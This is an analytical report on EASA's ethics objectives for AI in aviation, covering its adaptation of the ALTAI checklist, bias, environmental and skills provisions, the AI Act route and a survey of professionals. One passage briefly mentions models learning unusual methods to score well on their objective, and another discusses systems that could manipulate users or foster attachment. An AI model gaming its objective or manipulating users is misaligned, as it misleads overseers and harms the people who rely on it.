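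EASA regards four questions as outside its remit and expects a competent European or national authority to assess the answers. The questions concern effects on society and democracy (G6.i), two aspects of the effect on human work (G6.d and G6.f), and external audits of ethical concerns (G7.c). In the main text, however, EASA tells applicants to consider the questions on work and society only if the impact is relevant to safety. A system that halves the number of controllers without making flights less safe would not meet that condition. The annex repeats the instruction without the condition, so it is unclear which version applies.

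EASA sets aside the questions on accessibility, including whether people with disabilities can use the system (G5.f to G5.h), arguing that aviation products are typically for people with specific licences and skills. That is reasonable for a cockpit, but less convincing for some of EASA's other use cases, such as software that helps extract data from safety reports, because an analyst who uses a screen reader could do that work.

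The deferred questions include whether the organisation consulted workers and their unions before introducing the system (G6.e). EASA left this to Issue 3, along with standards for data governance (G3.h).

Another omission seems to come from the layout of the original list. Question G2.u, on online learning, includes a sub-question about whether the developer has considered that the system may learn "novel or unusual methods to score well on its objective function". EASA doesn't accept online learning, so it doesn't answer the sub-question separately. But a model can also learn such methods during ordinary training and keep them after its developers freeze it. For example, if every runway photograph in a dataset comes from the same camera and the other images don't, a network may score well by recognising the camera's blur, without learning what a runway looks like. Meeting EASA's objectives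 on data, testing and explainability might reveal the problem, but the annex contains no instruction for applicants to look for it.

### Leaving out the general public

Many of the original questions cover "subjects" as well as users. Subjects are the people a system affects, and EASA says that in aviation this means the general public. EASA removed them from the questions, arguing that the public's safety follows from compliance with EU aviation rules and, for AI, with the Concept Paper. The ethics assessment can therefore focus on the safety of users and end users, "which in turn ensures the safety of the general public".

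This is a reasonable argument about safety. Passengers share the pilot's risk, and the safety assessment considers harm to people on the ground. The argument is weaker for a drone operator, who is safe wherever the drone comes down, although the safety assessment still applies. But many questions about subjects concern matters other than safety, such as whether people know that an algorithm made a decision, whether the data represents them, and whether some groups are worse affected than others.

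For the question about disproportionately affected groups, a sub-question of G5.i, EASA refers applicants to the safety assessment. That assessment deals with failures, but a tool could affect a group disproportionately without failing. For example, an air traffic tool might move arrivals to a route over a particular town, exposing it to the noise even if flights remain just as safe.

EASA does consider the public in some places. The environmental analysis covers human health and noise around airports, and EASA expects organisations to give third parties, including subjects, a way to report risks or bias. However, it interprets the ALTAI's question about redress (G7.h) as a matter of safety nets and continuous safety assessment. These may prevent the harm from happening again, but they offer no remedy to someone the system has already harmed.

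### Overreliance, attachment and manipulation

Under ET-02, the applicant ensures that the system "bears no risk" of creating overreliance or attachment, stimulating addictive behaviour, or manipulating the end user. EASA considers systems that could do any of these unacceptable in aviation. This is much stricter than the ALTAI, whose matching question (G1.f) is about which of these risks exist and what the organisation has done about them.

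EASA defines attachment as a strong emotional bond with the system. It considers reliance to be overreliance when the end user can no longer oversee the system. A pilot who trusts a suggested radio frequency but could notice a wrong one is relying on the tool, but not overrelying on it. The means of compliance is therefore a test by the applicant to verify that end users can oversee the system. Guidance on explanations to the end user further reduces the risk of manipulation.

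Requiring applicants to show that there is no risk of overreliance conflicts with EASA's response to another ALTAI question, G1.c. There, EASA calls overreliance a safety risk that "may occur in operations", to be monitored in service and prevented through training. If an applicant could show in advance that there was no such risk, there would be nothing to monitor. The test under ET-02 can't rule out the risk, because it shows only that pilots can catch errors during an evaluation, not that they will keep checking after the system has been right many times.

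ET-02 is easier to apply if read as a ban on designs that encourage these behaviours, with training and monitoring to address any remaining overreliance. This is an interpretation, since EASA doesn't reconcile the two passages. Its stated reason for the ban refers only to "the current state of technology".

The objective matters most for systems like Proxima, which may start conversations with a pilot flying alone. The ALTAI has a question on simulated social interaction (G1.e), but EASA decided that its objectives for human-AI collaboration were enough. A test of oversight would probably miss attachment, because a pilot can be fond of a system and still correct it.

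### Personal data and disclosure

ET-03 requires the applicant to comply with EU and national data protection law, involving its data protection officer and the national authority. The applicant confirms this to EASA, for example with a record or a data protection impact assessment, which examines how processing personal data could affect the people concerned. The applicant already has these data protection duties, but ET-03 also requires it to show EASA that it has considered them. This could take substantial work for a system that tracks a pilot's eyes or measures brain signals. Issue 2 has no guidance yet on who owns the data from such interactions or how others may use it.

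Under ET-05, the applicant tells end users that they are interacting with an AI-based system and whether it records personal data about them. A user manual or the system itself can provide this information. The controller who talks to Proxima over the radio is an end user and has to know that the voice may be artificial. A passenger who hears a synthetic cabin announcement is not an end user, so ET-05 wouldn't apply. Annex 5 never cites ET-05, even for the two questions on whether people know they are dealing with AI (G1.b and G4.i), where it refers to training and licensing instead.

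### Unfair bias

ET-04 requires the applicant to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias in the data and the model, but EASA limits this to bias that could harm performance and safety. The applicant complies by raising awareness among everyone involved in development, through a policy, procedures, guidance or controls. If the applicant finds no impact on diversity, non-discrimination or fairness, it records that result and does not have to assess this gear further.

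A speech model that mishears pilots with certain accents would be within scope, because a misheard instruction is dangerous. Besides the awareness measures, EASA relies here on checks that the data is representative and on robustness tests that cover specific groups. But the limit in ET-04 could exclude bias in software that grades trainee pilots, another application for which EASA plans guidance. If the software marked one group slightly too low, everyone who passed might still be competent, and the harm would be to the careers of those who failed.

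EASA defines fairness as equal opportunities and non-discriminatory practices for users and end users. The ALTAI also has sub-questions on whether the developer consulted the affected communities about the definition and measured fairness quantitatively. EASA requires neither. It says its definition comes from EU non-discrimination guidelines, so the communities count as considered and an applicant who uses the definition needs no metrics. This doesn't follow, because someone still has to check whether the system meets the definition.

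Rajamäki and colleagues used the unmodified list to assess three health projects, which received 43 recommendations on diversity and fairness, more than on any other requirement, including consulting communities and setting quantitative metrics. Home care for older people raises these issues more often than runway detection does, so an aviation applicant might receive fewer. A better defence of EASA's position is that its job is safety and environmental protection, while employment and equality law deal with discrimination. That would justify leaving fairness to other authorities, as EASA does with democracy, but EASA doesn't explicitly do so.

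### The environment

The analysis under ET-06 covers harm to the environment and human health over the system's whole life, from development to disposal, and the applicant plans measures to reduce it. EASA lists these points as a minimum:

- extra energy use or carbon emissions compared with systems that don't use AI
- effects on regulated noise, emissions and fuel venting
- effects on environmental performance in operation, such as fuel consumption and noise around airports
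- rebound effects, such as an increase in traffic
- direct effects on human health, including physical, mental and moral integrity

Unlike ET-04, this objective has no safety condition, probably because environmental protection is part of EASA's remit. Assessing the rebound effect is demanding for a single applicant. A tool that lets aircraft land closer together may save fuel on each flight but also make room for more flights, and whether those flights are added depends on airports and airlines. EASA acknowledges that there is no agreed international method for assessing the environmental impact of software and suggests criteria from the German Environment Agency as one starting point. The applicant must analyse and reduce the harm, but EASA sets no limit on it.

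### New skills and lost skills

ET-07 and ET-08 are closest to what aviation organisations already do. Under ET-07, the applicant compares past working practice with what the new system requires, identifies the new skills users and end users need, and closes the gaps. EASA expects theoretical and practical training followed by on-the-job mentoring.

Under ET-08, the applicant assesses which existing skills people may lose because the system now does the work. The applicant then provides ways to keep those skills, such as practice in a controlled environment, and evaluates them at the end of the training. The means of compliance depend on the AI level, and EASA expects more stringent analysis and training at Level 2B than at Level 2A.

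If Proxima, for example, has been doing much of the routine work for years, a pilot may be out of practice at flying by hand when the autopilot disconnects. A check at the end of a course wouldn't detect a decline in skill that sets in later, so the refresher training that EASA mentions in Annex 5 is probably the more important measure.

### No worked example

None of the use cases in Issue 2 has a section on ethics. The trustworthiness analyses for Daedalean's landing guidance and the radio-frequency tool each consist of a safety assessment and an information security assessment. The write-ups of Boeing's taxi system and Proxima describe the system and its operation but contain no section for a safety, information security or ethics assessment. EASA does say that the use cases apply the guidance only partially.

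An ethics assessment of the landing system might be short, because the system processes pictures of runways and most of the work would concern overreliance, training and energy use. Proxima would be a much better test, since it could monitor the pilot's body, hold conversations and take over tasks that the pilot used to practise. Without such an example, applicants can't see how much evidence EASA would accept as showing "no risk" of attachment, or how detailed an analysis of lost skills should be.

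## How the ethics objectives are becoming rules and how aviation has responded

The ethics objectives are not yet law, so an applicant who doesn't know how much evidence one needs can still discuss it with EASA. The ALTAI is voluntary, and the Concept Paper binds an applicant only where EASA invokes it in a particular certification project. General rules would leave less room for discussion, so their exact wording matters more. EASA seems to have changed some of that wording already.

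### The route through Article 108

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in Chapter III, Section 2. These cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act draws on the work of the expert group that wrote the ALTAI. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) notes that the preamble refers to the group's ethics guidelines, and that Recital 165 encourages providers of high-risk systems to adopt further requirements based on them. Adopting these further requirements is voluntary, so the Act does not make the ALTAI compulsory.

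Most of the Act's obligations do not apply to aircraft directly. Instead, Article 108 amends Regulation 2018/1139, the basic EU law on civil aviation. The amendment requires the European Commission to take the Section 2 requirements into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules for AI systems that are safety components. The Commission does not have to copy these requirements, so EASA, which drafts the rules, can fit them to existing certification methods and add provisions that Section 2 doesn't contain, such as one on emotional attachment.

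Article 108 originally covered airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that would also change the aviation regulation. According to the legislative tracker BILL, the proposal added the same duty to Articles 27 and 31, on aircrew and air operations. Niestadt (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, describes the aviation changes as minor. They could matter more for ethics than for engineering, because aircrew rules cover pilot training, where biased software could damage a trainee's career. However, the duty concerns only safety components, and a program for grading trainees may not be one.

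EASA is doing this work under rulemaking task RMT.0742. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the task on Issue 2 of the Concept Paper and divide it into four parts. EASA first drafts a general framework, then generic means of compliance and guidance. It then adapts the rules for the aviation domains in Article 108, and finally for other domains such as aerodromes. The document lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that EASA intends to amend, including those on air operations, air traffic controllers' licences and ground handling.

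NPA 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025, covers the general part and proposes detailed specifications (DS.AI). EASA normally issues such specifications by its own decision, and they become compulsory only when a regulation or a project's certification requirements refer to them. Airlines would therefore probably be little affected directly until EASA completes the second proposal, which is to apply the framework to each domain.

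### The timetable

AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation on the first NPA, and 120magl gave the deadline as 10 February 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) says comments closed in March, so EASA apparently allowed more time. In September EASA still had to respond to the comments and had not yet published the second NPA, which was planned for 2026.

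EASA consulted until 12 August 2026 on Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, the last issue planned under the current roadmap. RMT.0742 is based on Issue 2, so the Level 3 systems that EASA explores in the new issue will need further rulemaking before they have their own specifications.

The AI Act's dates have moved too. Parliament voted for the Digital Omnibus in June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The resulting Regulation 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final text sets fixed dates for the high-risk obligations, although the Commission had wanted to link their start to the readiness of standards and other support. Stand-alone high-risk systems have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August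 2028, the latter date according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*.

Neither date is a deadline for an applicant seeking approval for a landing system, for example, because that applicant has to follow aviation rules. The Omnibus proposal set a separate application date for Articles 102 to 110 of the Act, which include Article 108. The postponement may still ease some of the pressure on EASA, since other industries will also be waiting for their detailed requirements.

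### What changed in the ethics objectives

Issue 1 of the Concept Paper, EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, covered only systems that support a human. EASA says Issue 2 developed the ethics-based assessment further and added guidance for Level 2. The added guidance covers systems like Proxima, for which attachment and manipulation are more plausible concerns than for a tool that suggests a radio frequency.

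The next version appears in *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a set of slides by David Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia. The slides present four provisions as part of the rulemaking and invite comments on the NPA. The table compares the provisions with Issue 2.

| Subject | Issue 2 | Provisions in Waller's slides |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics-based assessment | Required for any system that uses machine learning | Required, to identify potential risks from using the system |
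| Unfair bias | Avoid it where it could harm performance and safety | Avoid it "during the operations"; no safety condition |
| Attachment, addictive behaviour, manipulation | No risk allowed; the objective also covers overreliance | No risk allowed at Level 2; overreliance does not appear |
| Social acceptability | No separate objective | No "socially unacceptable characteristics" at Level 2 |

The four provisions, as summarised in the slides, do not cover data protection, telling end users that they are dealing with AI, the environment, or skills, though the full draft may. Data protection law applies regardless of EASA's rules, and training could fit under human factors or in the rules for each domain. It is less clear which other rules would require the environmental analysis, because Section 2 of the AI Act has no environmental requirement, although EASA's remit includes environmental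 protection.

If the ban no longer covers overreliance, EASA has removed the conflict in Issue 2 between ruling overreliance out in advance and monitoring it in service. The AI Act also treats overreliance as something to manage. Article 14, which Waller quotes as a starting point, is about people remaining aware of a "possible tendency" to over-rely on a system's output. This approach assumes the tendency will persist and gives people a way to deal with it.

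The new wording on bias is also closer to the Act. Article 10 covers bias likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination. Without the safety condition, biased grading of trainee pilots would count even if everyone who passed was competent. However, the phrase "during the operations" may add a different limit. It could mean only bias that appears in use, or it could exclude activities such as recruitment and training that take place away from flight operations.

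Restricting the attachment provision to Level 2 is harder to defend. The AI level depends on what a system decides and does, whereas attachment probably depends more on how it communicates. Lufthansa Group has investigated a troubleshooting assistant based on a large language model, and Kairós Aeroespacial has developed FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system that helps crews compare options. If such tools only advise, they belong at Level 1. Yet a mechanic who consults a conversational assistant every working day could grow attached to it even if it never takes an action. The restriction spares makers of simple displays from having to show that users won't become attached to them, but a limit based on conversation or simulated personality would do the same.

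The provision on socially unacceptable characteristics covers the system and its concept of operations, so an applicant could fail because of how people use a system as well as how it works. Waller's slides don't define "socially unacceptable". An applicant could reasonably guess that secretly recording a pilot's brain signals is unacceptable, but would have more trouble judging a single-pilot airliner that engineers consider safe and passengers dislike. Issue 2 removed the general public from most of the ALTAI's questions, but this provision seems to bring the public back into consideration. EASA's September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities also includes public confidence under the heading "Ethics and societal acceptance".

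### The survey of aviation professionals

Before drafting the rules, EASA surveyed people in aviation about their views on ethics. It published the results in September 2025 as *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* and said it would use them in its work on AI. According to Waller's slides, about 80% of the 231 respondents were men, 62% were between 40 and 59, and most had more than ten years' experience. About a fifth worked for national aviation authorities and the rest in technical fields. Just over three-quarters worked directly with AI-based systems.

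The survey used eight hypothetical scenarios:

- monitoring a pilot's physiological data
- supporting a pilot who may need to abandon a landing
- maintaining aircraft structures
- allocating airlines to airport terminals
- assigning crew members to flights
- recognising speech in voice communication
- losing skills because of AI
- teaming with AI, including new competencies and responsibility

Respondents rated their comfort, trust and acceptance. EASA defined comfort as feeling relaxed and free from negative thoughts, trust as believing that something is safe and reliable, and acceptance as being able to agree to it. These ratings can differ, since a pilot might believe that a heart-rate monitor is reliable and still object to wearing one.

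The main result is 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. In its press release, EASA (2025) describes this as the average acceptance of AI and takes it as a sign of cautious optimism. Waller reports the same number as the result on an "ethical scale" and gives separate averages for comfort, trust and acceptance, so the 4.4 may combine all three. Either way, it is only slightly above the midpoint of 4.

About two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one of the eight scenarios, but this doesn't necessarily mean that opposition to any one scenario was high. If respondents rejected each scenario 13% of the time, independently of the others, two-thirds would reject at least one. Sceptics are likely to reject several, so the average rejection rate was probably higher than 13%, but each scenario could still have had majority support.

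Respondents gave 2,395 reasons for not accepting AI. About 30% concerned the system itself, 28% its negative effects on people, 11% the use of their data, and 6% aviation safety. These percentages count reasons, and respondents gave about ten each on average, so someone who listed many reasons counts for more than someone who gave one serious objection. Performance problems can also threaten safety, so the low figure for safety depends partly on how EASA sorted the answers. Even so, many of the objections concerned effects on the people who work with AI, which a safety assessment might not cover.

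Respondents worried that people would lose knowledge and ability as AI took over tasks. They wanted continued manual practice, proper assessment of competence and suitable training, which is close to what ET-07 and ET-08 require. They also wanted to be able to treat an AI-based system as "merely a machine", which supports some provision on attachment.

Respondents wanted a very clear line between the human's responsibility and the system's, especially where the two share a task. None of the ethics objectives closely matches this demand on accountability. An AI-based system can't be held liable, so in practice someone has to divide responsibility among the pilot, the operator and the manufacturer. EASA's September 2026 paper still lists who remains responsible under advanced automation as a question for authorities to discuss with applicants.

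For six of the scenarios, Waller also reports how many respondents saw a need for regulation and how many wanted EASA to do the oversight.

| Scenario | Regulation needed | Oversight by EASA |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot physiological monitoring | 93.1% | 60.1% |
| Allocating airlines to terminals | 80.5% | 58.6% |
| Assigning crew to flights | 82.7% | 51.8% |
| Speech recognition | 87.9% | 58.8% |
| Risk of de-skilling | 89.2% | 76.5% |
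| Teaming with AI | 98.3% | 68.0% |

Four-fifths of respondents wanted regulation even for allocating airlines to terminals, which has little to do with safety. This gives some support to a bias provision that is not limited to cases that affect safety. Support for EASA as the overseer was lowest for crew assignment, perhaps because respondents saw it partly as an employment matter. But about a fifth of respondents worked for aviation authorities, and EASA was asking about its own role, so the sample probably leaned towards regulation by aviation bodies.

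A survey like this is good for finding out what worries experienced people and which uses worry them most. It can't show what share of Europe's pilots, controllers or mechanics hold a view, because the respondents had more direct experience of AI than most aviation workers and few were trainees, who may never acquire the manual skills that older colleagues fear losing. Small differences between scenarios also mean little. Even if EASA had chosen the 231 respondents at random, a figure of 80% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

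EASA will next survey the general public. money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* (2026) reported in July that the survey would use five scenarios: automatic drone landing, traffic management before flights, predictive maintenance, autonomous taxiing and airport planning. Maintenance and airport planning resemble scenarios in the first survey, so EASA can compare passengers' and professionals' answers on those two topics. The agency says that public opinion will not decide whether a system gets approval, but also that it won't introduce a technically safe system without regard to ethics and trust. These statements are consistent if the draft provision on social acceptability rules out a few specific practices, but not if it requires an applicant to show that most people approve of the system.

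### Pilots and the training industry

A month into the consultation, IFALPA, the worldwide federation of airline pilots' associations, and its European counterpart, the European Cockpit Association (ECA), published a joint position on AI in general, *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025). They accept that AI can improve decisions, data analysis and safety oversight. They want explainable systems, protection of privacy and training that preserves core flying skills, and they insist that AI support pilots without replacing them.

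Much of this agrees with EASA's approach, but the two organisations also want humans to keep full control and accountability in all operations. Taken literally, that would exclude Level 2B, where the end user has only partial authority, and all of Level 3. Pilots' associations have an obvious interest in keeping pilots in the cockpit, but their concern is not only about jobs, since the survey's respondents, most of whom had technical or regulatory roles, also wanted humans to stay autonomous in making decisions and overseeing systems.

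The pilots' paper also calls for "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is. This is a better aim than preventing overreliance alone, because a pilot who ignores a correct warning is also dangerous. EASA's September paper also warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little. A calibrated-trust requirement would need a different test from the one in Issue 2, which checks only whether end users can oversee the system. The applicant would have to measure how often users accept wrong outputs and how often they reject right ones.

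The training industry is considering more immediate uses. One contributor to Halldale's report on the NPA expects machine learning to adapt lessons to each trainee, using the large amounts of data organisations collect in training and operations. Such a system would raise questions about privacy and fair treatment even if it never affected a flight, so a training company would need to know whether "during the operations" includes the classroom and the simulator. EASA could clarify this in its replies to the comments or in the second NPA.
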